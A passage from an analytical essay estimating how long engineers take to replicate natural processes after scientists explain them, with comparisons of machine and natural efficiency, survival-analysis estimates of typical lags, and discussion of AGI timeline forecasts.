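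The initiation date is usually earlier than a principle date would be. For the cystic fibrosis drug Kalydeco, initiation was in 1976, when geneticists were still looking for the inherited fault behind the disease. Researchers discovered the protein the drug acts on in the mid-1980s, and regulators approved the drug in 2012. The lag is 36 years from initiation but about 27 from the discovery of the protein.

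Differences like this explain much of the disagreement between studies. Jörg Eder and colleagues counted from papers that described a target or a promising compound, and found a median of 22 years to approval for drugs that were the first of their kind. For drugs in both samples, McNamee and colleagues' start dates were on average 12 years earlier, which accounts for most of the gap between 22 and 36 years. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* (McNamee and Ledley, 2017) applied a similar curve to a separate set of 138 cancer drugs and found an average of 44 years from initiation to first approval.

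In the 1990s, the economists Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson compiled histories of important drugs. McNamee and Ledley cite a lag of 19 years from this work, McNamee and colleagues cite 25, and a review by Morris and colleagues cites 28. The figures probably differ because they come from different articles and use different starting events.

Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues produced another common estimate, 24 years, in 2008. According to Science-Based Medicine's *the life cycle of translational research*, they chose treatments that at least one very highly cited study had claimed were effective, and measured the time from each treatment's first description or patent to the first such study. The middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years. Treatments that later research contradicted had a median lag of 44 years, compared with 17 for those that held up. Many of the contradicted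 treatments were old substances, such as vitamin E, for which someone claimed large benefits much later. A long lag in this sample therefore often indicates a doubtful claim rather than difficult engineering.

Morris and colleagues suggest that three teams measuring different stages might all have arrived at 17 years by accident, because citation indexes, archives and memories go back only so far, which limits the lags that anyone can measure. One study in their review that looked further back traced the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, over 306 years. The choice of lag affects policy. For British research on heart disease, the estimated yearly return from better health was 13 per cent with a lag of 10 years and 6 per cent with a lag of 25.

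The COVID-19 pandemic showed that the last stages can go much faster. Health researchers asked in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* how 17 years might become 17 months. British regulators authorised the first widely tested vaccine in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. As with fission, an emergency brought money and attention to a problem that researchers already understood well. But the vaccine relied on decades of earlier work on messenger RNA, which those 11 months don't include.

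Most promising discoveries never become treatments. Researchers followed 101 claims of clinical promise published in leading science journals between 1979 and 1983, and only five had led to a licensed treatment by 2003. The usual estimates of the lag from discovery to drug include only successes like those five.

### From a working prototype to wide use

Energy researchers have mostly studied what happens after a device works. Gross, Hanna and colleagues, in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (2018), followed 13 technologies from the first laboratory test of a prototype until the number in use reached 20 per cent of its peak. The median was 32 years; the LCD television took 20 and the car 69. The median was 43 years for the four ways of generating electricity and 27 for the other nine technologies, mostly consumer products. One likely reason is that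 power stations last for decades, so new kinds replace old ones slowly.

This count starts at about the time of first replication, which is where the 93-year count for flight ends. For solar power it starts in 1954, with the silicon cell at Bell Laboratories. That was roughly three-quarters of a century after scientists established, in the late 1870s, that light can generate electricity in selenium. Commercial supply to the German grid took another 37 years.

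The end date is provisional for many of the technologies because they are still spreading. For those, Gross and colleagues treated the latest number in use as the peak. Suppose 100 machines are in use at the time of the study. The technology counts as widespread from the year it reached 20, or 20% of the peak. If the total later grows to 500, the threshold rises to 100, and the date of wide use moves to the year of the study. The measured lags of technologies that keep spreading will therefore lengthen.

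Some of the delay comes from law rather than engineering. In Britain, efficient gas-fired power stations went from first commercial use to wide use in only five years, but after a 15-year moratorium on generating electricity from gas. Gross and colleagues also chose only technologies that had succeeded, partly because those had the best records.

Other researchers disagree about whether energy technologies have to spread slowly. Some estimate that groups of related technologies take 80 to 130 years to dominate the world market. Benjamin Sovacool, an energy policy researcher, objects that some transitions have been quick, such as France's move to nuclear power. Arnulf Grubler and colleagues reply that the quick cases mostly involved replacing an older technology, adopting one already tested elsewhere or offering buyers obvious benefits. Gross and colleagues think researchers disagree partly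 because they have no agreed definition of wide use.

New technologies now spread between countries faster than they used to. The telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, according to WIPO, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. But adoption begins only once a product exists, so faster adoption doesn't show that engineers are replicating natural processes any faster. ChatGPT also spread over an internet that had taken decades to build.

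Products that can't use existing networks in this way still spread slowly. Genetically modified crops take 16.5 years on average to go from discovery to regulatory approval, partly because developers have to adapt them to local soils, climates and pests. Nuclear power took 20 years to reach 1 per cent of the market in France, and solar power more than half a century to reach a significant share.

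### Small improvements and first replications

| Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patents that cite papers | Paper published | Patent application | about 6 years |
| Clean-energy patents | Paper published | Patent | about 5 years, later 8 |
| Directed research used in 20 weapon systems | Idea conceived | Use in a weapon system | about 9 years |
| Scientific articles | Article published | First citation in a patent | 10 years |
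| First drugs of their kind, 1999–2013 | Paper on the target or compound | Approval | 22 years |
| Highly cited treatments | First description or patent | First highly cited study | 24 years |
| 13 energy and consumer technologies | Laboratory prototype | 20 per cent of peak use | 32 years |
| 102 drugs, 2010–2014 | Research on the target takes off | Approval | 36 years |
| Cancer drugs | Research on the technology takes off | Approval | 44 years |

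These typical lags are all shorter than the 59 years for protein prediction, the 83 for controlled fusion and the 93 for flight. One reason is that most of the studies cover only part of the path from explanation to working device. Another is that they mostly count improvements, and an engineer making an improvement can build on a design that already works. Many patents protect improvements of this kind, and Hindsight's teams looked specifically for what had changed since the previous weapon.

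In the drug data, by contrast, later versions lengthen the measured lag. Of McNamee and colleagues' 102 drugs, 49 were follow-ons to an earlier drug of the same kind. Research on their targets typically took off around 1968, compared with 1978 for the first drugs of their kind, although regulators approved both groups in the same five years. A follow-on drug's lag, counted from the start of research on its target, is long even if patients have had a similar drug for years. The typical lag to the first drug of a kind is therefore probably a little shorter than 36 years.

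First replications are so rare that they hardly affect the averages in large samples. Adding one invention with flight's 93-year lag to Ahmadpoor and Jones's sample of patents would raise the mean lag by less than a day. A company planning its next battery or cancer drug can reasonably start from such averages, but they reveal little about how long it takes to do something for the first time.

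## How engineered systems compare with the natural originals

A lag ends when a machine first works, so its length doesn't show how well the machine performs compared with the natural original. The AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to quantify that difference in an informal document. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, used his comparisons in a 2020 forecast of human-level AI. Partly because of them, the forecast assumed that AI would need ten times as much computation as a brain, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

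| System | Measure | Compared with nature |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy use | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy use | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar cell | Efficiency | 10 times better |
| Solar cell | Time to repay its own cost in energy | 10,000 times worse |
| Chemical energy storage | The same | 100 times worse |
| V100 graphics chip (2017) | Computation per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
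| V100 graphics chip | Energy cost of manufacture | 10,000 times worse |
| Light detector | Performance for the power it uses | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Locomotion | Energy use | 100 times worse |

Christiano concluded that human artefacts typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as their natural counterparts to perform equally well. He thought manufacturing costs differed by a further factor of 100 to 10,000.

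The payback and manufacturing rows are the least reliable, because Christiano converted prices into energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. By that method, a solar panel that costs $1 per watt takes 20 kilowatt-hours per watt to make, and needs 4,000 days of sunshine to repay that energy. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day, which gives a ratio of 8,000. But most of a panel's price pays for labour, equipment and profit. Studies that add up the energy manufacturers use generally find that a panel repays it in about a year, which would cut the ratio to about 700.

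### Dialysis, step by step

A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts and runs for about 10 hours a week, so Christiano put its average power at 170 watts. He had no figure for kidneys. He took the body's total of about 80 watts, guessed that kidneys make up 0.5 per cent of its mass, and assumed that they use energy in proportion. That gave him about half a watt:

170 W ÷ 0.5 W = 340

The table rounds this up to 1,000.

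The assumption about kidneys is wrong, because they make up 0.4 per cent of body weight but use about 7 per cent of the body's resting energy, according to Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Resting energy expenditure and kidney disease*. That is 5.6 watts, which lowers the ratio to 30.

Christiano's figure for the machine is better supported. *Green nephrology and eco-dialysis*, a position statement by the Italian Society of Nephrology, cites Australian measurements of 6.2 kilowatt-hours a session for a machine with its own water treatment, and 12.0 to 19.6 in clinics with a central system. *Allo-Hemodialysis* gives 7 to 16. At the usual three sessions a week, these figures average 110 to 350 watts over the week, or 20 to 60 times what kidneys use.

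However, three dialysis sessions a week clear only around a tenth as much waste as healthy kidneys. Per unit of waste removed, the machine uses perhaps 200 to 600 times as much energy as the kidneys. So Christiano's figure of 340 is reasonable, but only because he underestimated the kidneys' energy use by about as much as he overestimated how much waste the machine removes.

### Hearts

The heart row doesn't survive a similar check. Christiano put the heart's consumption at 2.5 watts and thought, from some quick searching, that an artificial heart draws much less than 50. *One Thousand Dollar Assist Heart Pump for Patients from Developing Countries* describes an implantable pump that weighs 150 grams and draws 9.6 watts while moving 9 litres of blood a minute against a pressure of 120 millimetres of mercury. The useful power is flow multiplied by pressure:

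0.00015 m³/s × 16,000 Pa = 2.4 W

The pump therefore converts a quarter of its electricity into pumping power. *Is There a Chronic Elevation in Organ-Tissue Sleeping Metabolic Rate*, a study of runners, assumes that heart tissue uses 440 kilocalories per kilogram a day. At that rate, a 300-gram natural heart would use 6.4 watts. At rest it delivers a little over 1 watt of pumping power, so it is just under 20 per cent efficient.

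By this measure the two are about equal. The pump assists only one side of the heart, and the comparison uses the pump's best performance, but correcting for these wouldn't change the result by a factor of 10, let alone 100. The heart still lasts far longer. The pump once ran for 14 months in a laboratory, and *The Total Artificial Heart* reports that an Australian patient lived with a full replacement, the BiVACOR, for 100 days before receiving a transplant.

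### Chips and brains

Christiano estimated that the V100 performs 50 trillion operations a second at 300 watts and the brain 1,000 trillion at 20 watts, which makes the brain 300 times more efficient. He then reduced the gap by about a factor of ten, partly because chips move more data per operation and partly because he thought the V100 worked at higher precision than the brain needs. The V100 data sheet (NVIDIA, 2019) gives a peak of 125 trillion operations a second, so he may have been allowing for chips seldom running at their peak.

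By late 2026 the V100 was three or four generations old. NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 of its Rubin chips and perform 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, the precision Christiano thought best suited to the brain.

7 × 10²⁰ ÷ 10⁸ W = 7 × 10¹² operations per second per watt

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, finds a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible, and thinks 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough. The brain has up to about 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), and each passes a signal about once a second, so counting each signal as one operation, which might be reasonable, gives the middle figure. Dividing these figures by the brain's power use of 20 watts gives the table below.

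| Machine | Operations per second per watt | If the brain needs 10¹³ | If 10¹⁵ | If 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16-bit | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | about equal | 120 times worse | 12,000 times worse |
| Rubin data centre, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² | 3 times better | 30 times worse | 3,000 times worse |
| Rubin data centre, 8-bit | 7 × 10¹² | 14 times better | 7 times worse | 700 times worse |

The V100 row counts only the chip, while the Rubin rows include the rest of the data centre. All three rows use peak speeds, which real programs don't reach. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the improvement from the top row to the bottom row comes from using less precise numbers.

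The power figures come from measurement or from manufacturers, but the figure for the brain's computation is a guess. Carlsmith calls his numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations and stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. Older estimates vary even more, from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, though Carlsmith thinks more than 10²¹ is unlikely to be needed.

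The comparison also has a conceptual problem, because Carlsmith estimates how much computing would be enough to match the brain with the right software, not how many operations the brain performs. Better software could lower that estimate, which would make the brain look less efficient even though it had not changed. At ordinary arithmetic, a Rubin data centre is already more than ten trillion times as efficient as a person who does one short multiplication a second.

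### The energy cost of flight

A common measure of transport efficiency is the mass moved times the distance, divided by the energy used. AI Impacts calculates 0.02 to 0.06 kilogram-metres per joule for the 1903 Wright Flyer, and 0.036 to 0.12 for the Wrights' Model B of 1910.

For a modern aircraft, take a Boeing 747 that weighs 320 tonnes in mid-flight and burns about 12 litres of fuel, or 420 megajoules, per kilometre:

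320,000 kg × 1,000 m ÷ 420,000,000 J ≈ 0.8

A wandering albatross weighs about 9 kilograms, uses roughly 3.5 megajoules of food energy a day at sea and can cover 500 kilometres in that time. That is about 1.3 kilogram-metres per joule, compared with only about 0.1 for a pigeon flapping steadily. Both figures are rough, but the difference is large enough that some error would not eliminate it.

The albatross is more efficient than the airliner, and the airliner is about eight times as efficient as the pigeon. The albatross does so well because it hardly flaps and takes most of its energy from the wind, which the calculation leaves out. A sailplane also flies on moving air and burns no fuel once it is up. The best sailplanes glide about three times as far as an albatross for each metre of height they lose, but they are much bigger. When researchers compared gliding birds with drones of similar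 size, the measurements of the birds were too uncertain to show which were more efficient.

The result depends as much on the measure as on the bird. Measured by mass times distance per unit of energy, the albatross is 20 to 65 times more efficient than the Flyer. Measured by distance per unit of energy, which AI Impacts also uses, the albatross is roughly 800 to 1,800 times more efficient, mostly because it is much lighter.

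### Five questions from AI Impacts

The figures above allow partial answers to the five questions that AI Impacts set in 2019 for its unfinished comparison of evolution and engineering.

1. *How long do engineers take to go from half of nature's performance to matching, doubling or tripling it?* For chips, about two years per doubling. The energy efficiency of leading chips has risen by about 40 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), so going from half the brain's efficiency to triple it would take a little over five years. Solar cells had no such period, because the 1954 silicon cell was already well ahead of a crop. Airliners have passed half the albatross's efficiency and stayed below parity for decades.

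2. *What does the performance curve look like around parity?* If the brain needs only 10¹³ operations a second, chips overtook it shortly after the V100, and the trend did not visibly bend there. If it needs 10¹⁵, parity is about six years away at 40 per cent a year. Chip designers aren't aiming at the brain's efficiency, so there is little reason to expect a jump when they reach it.

3. *How efficient are the first machines that match nature's performance?* In flight, not very. The Flyer weighed 340 kilograms with its pilot, while the heaviest flying birds weigh less than 20, so it beat every living bird at lifting weight on its first day. It did this at a few per cent of the albatross's efficiency.

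4. *How long do engineers then take to find a more efficient design?* Against the pigeon, the Model B may have been level within seven years, at the top of its range. Against the albatross, powered aircraft have taken at least 123 years so far.

5. *How similar are the first equally good designs to nature's?* Hardly similar at all. Kidneys filter a large volume of fluid out of the blood and take most of it back, whereas a dialysis machine runs the blood past 120 to 192 litres of prepared fluid per session. The BiVACOR pumps with a spinning disc held up by magnets, and imitates a pulse by changing speed.

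Only the answers to the last question are largely consistent across problems. That gives some reason to expect that AI will be a functional substitute for the brain, but little evidence of when it will arrive.

### Is the gap really two to three powers of ten?

Six of Christiano's nine rows compare running efficiency, which is also what his general claim is about. In orders of magnitude, using the midpoint where he gives a range, the gaps in those six rows are 3, 1.5, −1, 1.5, 3.5 and 2. They average 1.75, slightly below the two to three he claims in general, and only dialysis and locomotion fall clearly within that range.

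The spread is more of a problem than the average. The standard deviation is about 1.6. Even if the six were a random sample from a bell curve, the usual formula for predicting a seventh would give a 95 per cent range of

1.75 ± 2.57 × 1.57 × √(1 + 1/6) ≈ −2.6 to 6.1

That runs from 400 times better than nature to a million times worse, which would be little help to anyone forecasting a new technology.

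The sample is also not random. Christiano acknowledged that a more representative one would be good, but said it is hard to define what that would mean. He also pointed out that an artificial organ 100 times less efficient than the real one is often useless as an implant, so nobody builds it and it never enters the table. The table also leaves out cargo capacity and arithmetic, where machines easily outperform nature. Some of the entries are poorly supported. The document contains no calculation for locomotion, and its calculation for chemical storage gives a ratio of about 1,700, while the table lists 100.

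The gap also changes over time. Christiano mentions a processor from 2000 that performed 500 million operations a second at 20 watts, which makes it 2 million times less efficient than a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. The V100 was 120 times less efficient than the brain, and a Rubin data centre is 7 times less efficient. The gap shrank from six powers of ten to less than one in 26 years, and was "two to three" for only part of that time. Christiano's regularity therefore looks more like a description of some technologies in the late 2010s than a rule about engineering.

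### Useful long before parity

An animal has to live on the food it can find, so wasting energy can kill it. Engineers can plug a machine into the grid or fill it with petrol, and their customers mostly care about price, speed or whether it works at all. Kokotajlo similarly argues that evolution tends to produce complex, efficient designs even where a simple, inefficient one would suit human purposes almost as well, or better.

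The electricity for a dialysis session costs a few dollars under most household tariffs, which matters little to someone whose kidneys have failed. The electricity to match a brain with chips would also be cheap. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, the top of Carlsmith's range, a Rubin data centre is 700 times less efficient than the brain and would need 14 kilowatts to match it. At Christiano's electricity price, that would cost 70 cents an hour, well below almost any wage in a rich country, though the chips themselves would cost far more than the electricity.

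Efficiency matters much more when a machine has to carry its own energy. A portable dialysis machine that drew an average of 170 watts would need about 4 kilowatt-hours a day, which would take some 16 kilograms of good lithium cells to store. But even a machine that carries its own energy only needs to be light enough for its job. The Wright Flyer could use energy far less efficiently than an albatross because it only had to stay up for 59 seconds.

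## Estimating a typical lag from few, selected and unfinished cases

Pooling the cases to get a single figure for the usual lag requires applying one rule to all of them. In the table below, each lag runs from the principle date to the first replication, however poor the machine was. This rule shortens the familiar lag for protein prediction, which now ends in 2004, when a single blind prediction came close to atomic accuracy, instead of 2020. It also excludes the fusion power plant, since supplying a grid is practical use. "No model" means that the builders weren't imitating anything in nature, and a dash means that there is no clear date.

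| Process | Principle date | Design-theory date | First replication | L | Parity and its measure | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISPR gene editing | 2012 | 2012 | 2013 | under 1 | — | copied |
| Gecko adhesion | 2002 | 2002 | 2003 | 1 | — | copied |
| Fission chain reaction | 1939 | 1942 | 1942 | 4 | — | no model |
| Hydrogen from light | 1960 | — | 1972 | 12 | by 2011, energy stored | substituted |
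| Insect flight | 1996 | — | 2013 | 17 | not by 2025, carrying its own power | copied |
| Radio waves | 1865 | — | 1887 | 22 | — | no model |
| Maser | 1917 | 1951 | 1954 | 37 | — | no model |
| Protein prediction | 1961 | — | 2004 | 43 | 2020, accuracy of laboratory measurement | substituted |
| Laser | 1917 | 1958 | 1960 | 43 | — | no model |
| Starch from carbon dioxide | 1960 | — | 2021 | 61 | 2021, rate per milligram of catalyst | mixed |
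| Controlled fusion | 1939 | 1955 | 2022 | 83 | — | mixed |
| Powered flight | 1810 | 1901–02 | 1903 | 93 | 1903, weight lifted | substituted |
| Simulated folding of ordinary proteins | 1961 | — | not yet | over 65 | — | copied |
| Leaf that feeds and repairs itself | 1960 | — | not yet | over 66 | — | copied |
| Electricity from sunlight | 1960 | 1949 | 1954 | −6 | 1954, efficiency | substituted |
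| Vaccination | 1876 | — | 1796 | −80 | — | copied |
| Nitrogen fixation | 1992 | — | 1909 | −83 | — | substituted |
| Steam engine | 1824 | — | 1712 | −112 | — | no model |

Sixteen of the 18 lags have ended. They range from −112 to 93 years, with a median of 14.5, and four (a quarter) are negative, meaning the machine came before the explanation. That share can't be used to estimate how often machines come first, because three of the four cases are in the table to show that this can happen. The median isn't much more reliable, since adding or removing a couple of negative cases would shift it by years.

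A team that has an explanation but no machine already knows its lag will be positive, so it can leave out the four negative cases. The median of the 12 positive lags that have ended is 29.5 years, which is still too low because it ignores the two cases that haven't ended.

### What happens when unfinished cases drop out

Deleting unfinished cases mostly removes long lags, which pulls the median down. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) simulated waiting times for 1,000 patients, with a true median of 25, and cut off about 31 per cent of them at random, as the end of a study would. Deleting the cut-off cases gave a median of 22.06, while the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which keeps them, gave 25.09. The error was larger for longer waits. The true 75th percentile was 35.37, but deletion gave 30.42.

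Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published their estimator in 1958, and medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live. It works by breaking a long wait into short ones. For a process to go 12 years without a replication, it must first go four years without one and then get through the next eight. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain that multiplying the chances of getting through each stretch gives the chance of the whole wait:

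S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), for every tᵢ up to and including t

S(t) is the estimated probability that a lag is longer than t years. Each tᵢ is a lag at which at least one replication happened, dᵢ is the number of replications at that lag, and nᵢ is the number of cases still waiting just before it. The symbol ∏ means that we multiply the bracketed terms. An unfinished case counts in nᵢ for as long as we know it was waiting, but never counts in dᵢ.

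Fourteen cases go into the calculation, 12 finished and two not. CRISPR's lag of under a year counts as 1.

| Lag in years (tᵢ) | Still waiting (nᵢ) | Replicated (dᵢ) | 1 − dᵢ/nᵢ | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2 | 12/14 | 0.857 |
| 4 | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 0.786 |
| 12 | 11 | 1 | 10/11 | 0.714 |
| 17 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.643 |
| 22 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.571 |
| 37 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.500 |
| 43 | 7 | 2 | 5/7 | 0.357 |
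| 61 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.286 |
| 83 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.143 |
| 93 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The count n falls from 5 to 2 between the rows for 61 and 83 years, but only one of those three cases finished. The other two, protein simulation and the leaf, leave the count unfinished at 65 and 66 years.

The median is the lag at which S(t) equals 0.5. Here S(t) is exactly 0.5 from 37 to 43 years, so the median is about 40 years, ten years longer than the figure without the unfinished cases. If the two unfinished cases were counted as finished at 65 and 66 years, the median would be the same, because both are well past it. But this would understate the share of cases still waiting after 70 years, giving 14 per cent instead of the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 29 per cent.

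The estimate falls to zero at 93 years only because the longest lag in the table, flight's, has ended. That is no reason to think engineers replicate everything within 93 years.

### The chance of success in the next few decades

Forecasters usually start partway through a lag. Suppose a process has gone t years without a replication and we want the chance of one within the next h years. The share of all cases that finish in that window is S(t) − S(t + h), and only a share S(t) gets as far as year t, so

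chance = [S(t) − S(t + h)] ÷ S(t) = 1 − S(t + h)/S(t)

For a process explained 30 years ago, the chance of replication within another 20 is

1 − S(50)/S(30) = 1 − 0.357/0.571 ≈ 0.38

This agrees with a simple count, in which eight cases were still waiting after 30 years and three of them (the maser, the laser and protein prediction) finished by year 50. Counting is harder with unfinished cases. Five cases were still waiting after 60 years. By year 90, two of them had finished, one had not, and the status of the other two is unknown. Treating the unknown cases as failures gives a 40 per cent chance of finishing by year 90, and leaving them out gives 67 per cent. The formula gives 1 − 0.143/0.357, or 60 per cent.

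Three successes out of eight is very little evidence. Even if the eight were a random sample, which they aren't, a 95 per cent range for the true chance of success would run from about 9 to 76 per cent. The range for the median is also wide, from 12 years to at least 65. *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* (Dudley, Wickham and Coombs, 2016) cites a recommendation to stop drawing the curve of a small study once fewer than ten patients remain. By that standard, the curve here should stop at 17 years, before it reaches its median.

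### Moving the start and the finish

The dates are choices too, so the calculation is worth repeating with others.

One alternative is to measure each lag from the design-theory date wherever the table has one. This shortens the lag from 93 years to about 2 for flight, from 43 to 2 for the laser, from 37 to 3 for the maser, from 83 to 67 for fusion, and to less than a year for fission.

Another way to measure the lag starts from the same date, when the principle was understood, but ends only when a machine did a practical job or matched nature. The lag is then 11 years for CRISPR (an approved therapy), 12 for gecko adhesion (a person climbing a glass wall), 15 for fission (power for a grid), 30 for radio (Marconi) and 59 for protein prediction (AlphaFold 2). Fusion becomes unfinished at 87 years. So do insect flight, at 29 years in 2025, and sugar, at 66, if one device has to do the whole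 job. The dates for the other cases don't change.

The last alternative goes back to the original dates and drops fission, radio, the maser and the laser, whose builders had no natural model.

| Version | Median lag | Still waiting after 20 years | Chance of success between years 30 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle date to first replication | 37 to 43 years | 64% | 38% |
| Design-theory date to first replication | 12 to 17 years | 43% | 20% |
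| Principle date to practical use or parity | 43 years | 71% | 25% |
| Natural models only | 43 to 61 years | 60% | 17% |

All four versions are defensible. Their medians range from 12 to 61 years, and the estimated chance of replicating a process that is still unreplicated after 30 years varies by more than a factor of two. The choice of start date affects the median most.

The design-theory version has by far the shortest median but nearly the lowest chance of success after year 30. The quick cases finish within a few years of their design theory, so those still waiting after 30 years are the hard ones. A long wait is therefore evidence that the problem is hard, and subtracting the years already waited from the median would give a far too optimistic forecast.

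The median depends less on how finely we divide a process into cases. Three of the 14 cases are about photosynthesis and two are about proteins. If we keep only starch for photosynthesis and only prediction for proteins, the median is 37 years.

### Cases that never reached the table

Most of these processes were included because people still talk about them, so the set isn't a random sample of everything scientists have explained. Selecting for fame can make the estimated lag too long or too short.

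Some quick successes never become famous because historians seldom have a struggle to write about when engineers reproduce a mechanism within months. Similarly, a conjecture that somebody proves the following week rarely gets a name, so a list of named conjectures contains too many that stayed open for a long time. Alligon and colleagues describe the medical version, which statisticians call *left truncation*. A patient who dies before a registry starts following people never enters it, and an analyst who ignores this will overestimate how long patients live.

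The table also omits recently explained mechanisms that nobody has copied yet, which makes lags look shorter. Its two newest explanations, for CRISPR and gecko adhesion, both led to a device within about a year, but biologists have explained many other mechanisms since 2000. Adding five that remain uncopied after 26 years would raise the median only to 43 years, but the share of cases not copied within 25 years would rise from 57 to 68 per cent.

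Permanent failures matter most. Suppose that for every process in the table there is another that scientists understand equally well but engineers will never replicate. The chance for a process that has waited 30 years then becomes

1 − (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.357)/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.571) ≈ 0.14

That is down from 0.38. We invented the assumption of one failure per success, but leaving failures out also assumes, with no better basis, that there were none. Drug researchers can at least count their failures, because they record promising claims when they make them. Very few of those claims led to a licensed treatment.

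Some processes will stay uncopied because people lose interest, as could happen with the artificial leaf. Statisticians call an event that prevents the one being studied a *competing risk*. Treating abandoned efforts as ordinary unfinished cases makes copying look too likely. In Alligon and colleagues' example of transplant patients, treating deaths as unfinished cases gave a 52 per cent chance of relapse within five years, while the correct method gave 32 per cent.

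The Kaplan–Meier method also assumes that an unfinished case has the same prospects as any other case that has waited as long. Clark and colleagues warn that the method isn't valid if the reason an ending is missing from the data is related to the outcome. In a random sample, cutting off every case at today's date would be harmless, because the date doesn't depend on a case's difficulty. But the leaf and protein simulation are in the table partly because they are well-known unsolved problems, so they may be harder than the average process that has waited as long.

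### Reference class tennis

One person predicts that machines will soon match some natural process, because flight came soon after engines were light enough. Another replies that fusion has taken 87 years so far. Forecasters call this *reference class tennis*, and Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) applies the term to arguments that the physical economy could double as fast as a population of fruit flies. The complaint is that each side picks the reference class that suits it and then presents the result as what history shows.

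The complaint is largely fair. An optimist can cite fission and CRISPR from the table, a pessimist can cite fusion and the leaf, and both can give accurate dates. *Multitudinous outside views* points out that deciding which events are similar is subjective.

Forecasters can still make the choice visible. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to estimate the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human for no more money, and he deliberately ignored everything about how AI systems work or perform. He treated each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where AI research is usually said to have begun, as a trial that had failed. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/X, the chance of success within h more years after t failures is

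h ÷ (X − 1 + t + h)

Davidson's best guess was X = 300. With 64 failures by 2020 and 16 years to go, that gives a probability of 16/379, or about 4 per cent. He chose X by looking at four reference classes and judging how relevant each was.

| Davidson's reference class | Chance in the first year | Resulting chance by 2036 | His view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious field is trying to build | 1/300 to 1/50 | 4 to 12% | most informative |
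| Technology that transforms work and society | at most 1/130 | at most 8% | somewhat informative |
| High-impact technology that a field was trying to build in 2020 | at most 1/100 or 1/300 | at most 9 or 4% | weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6% | least informative |

A reader who disagrees can see which number to change. Davidson acknowledges that the first class is biased because successful fields come to mind more easily, and he set the low end of its range to allow for that. His central estimate also starts with a 10 per cent probability that AGI is impossible, which is one way to account for the failures missing from a list of successes.

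Davidson's start date matters as much as the principle date does in the table. With X = 100, he gets a chance of 12 per cent if serious attempts began in 2000, about 9 per cent if they began in 1956 and 3 per cent if they began in 1650. The chance falls to 0.2 per cent if they began in 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate their work. He calls that last figure misleading, because far less technological progress happened in an ancient year than in a modern one. When he weights the years by progress or population, the thousands of years before 1956 count as between 139 and 220 trials.

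The forecast also depends on the method. Davidson's formula with X = 41 has a median of 40 years, the same as the cases in the table. But after 30 years without success, it gives a 22 per cent chance of success within the next 20, compared with 38 per cent from the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The formula's figure is lower because it allows for problems that take centuries, and the table contains none.

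These figures need adjusting before they can serve as forecasts in late 2026, because there is already a great deal of direct evidence about what AI can do. Davidson meant his figure as a starting point, to which people would add such evidence.

Epoch AI suggests that forecasters examine the technology itself by defining it precisely, stating their assumptions about AI, and estimating the time or resources needed to build it. It cites two precedents. In 1903, the Russian rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose these examples because they support its argument. Adding both to the 14 cases makes little difference to the lags, giving a median of 37 to 41 years.

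Engineering analysis of this kind can show that something is possible and what it would need, which no list of past lags can do. It is less useful for predicting when it will happen, since Tsiolkovsky's calculation, for example, did not show whether space travel was ten years away or a hundred.

### Why some lags are short

The positive lags don't show that using a different mechanism saves time, though it should. The three substitutes took 12, 43 and 93 years. Three of the five copies took 1, 1 and 17 years, and the other two are still unfinished after more than 65. The quick copies seem to differ from the slow ones in the complexity of the mechanism. Gecko tape needs one kind of hair, whereas a self-repairing leaf needs thousands of parts that also maintain one another.

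Substitution has more effect on whether engineers have to wait for an explanation at all. They didn't have to wait for one to build the solar cell or develop Haber's ammonia process, which both have negative lags.

Whether the components already exist is, alone, a poor guide to the lag. Radio took 22 years even though spark coils already existed, while fission took four even though its builders needed purer materials than anyone had produced in bulk. A missing component can still delay everyone, as the lack of a suitable engine delayed powered flight.

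There is better evidence that concentrated effort shortens the lag. Once somebody was seriously trying, fission, the maser, the laser and powered flight each took about five years or less. Fusion, the exception, took decades of well-funded work.

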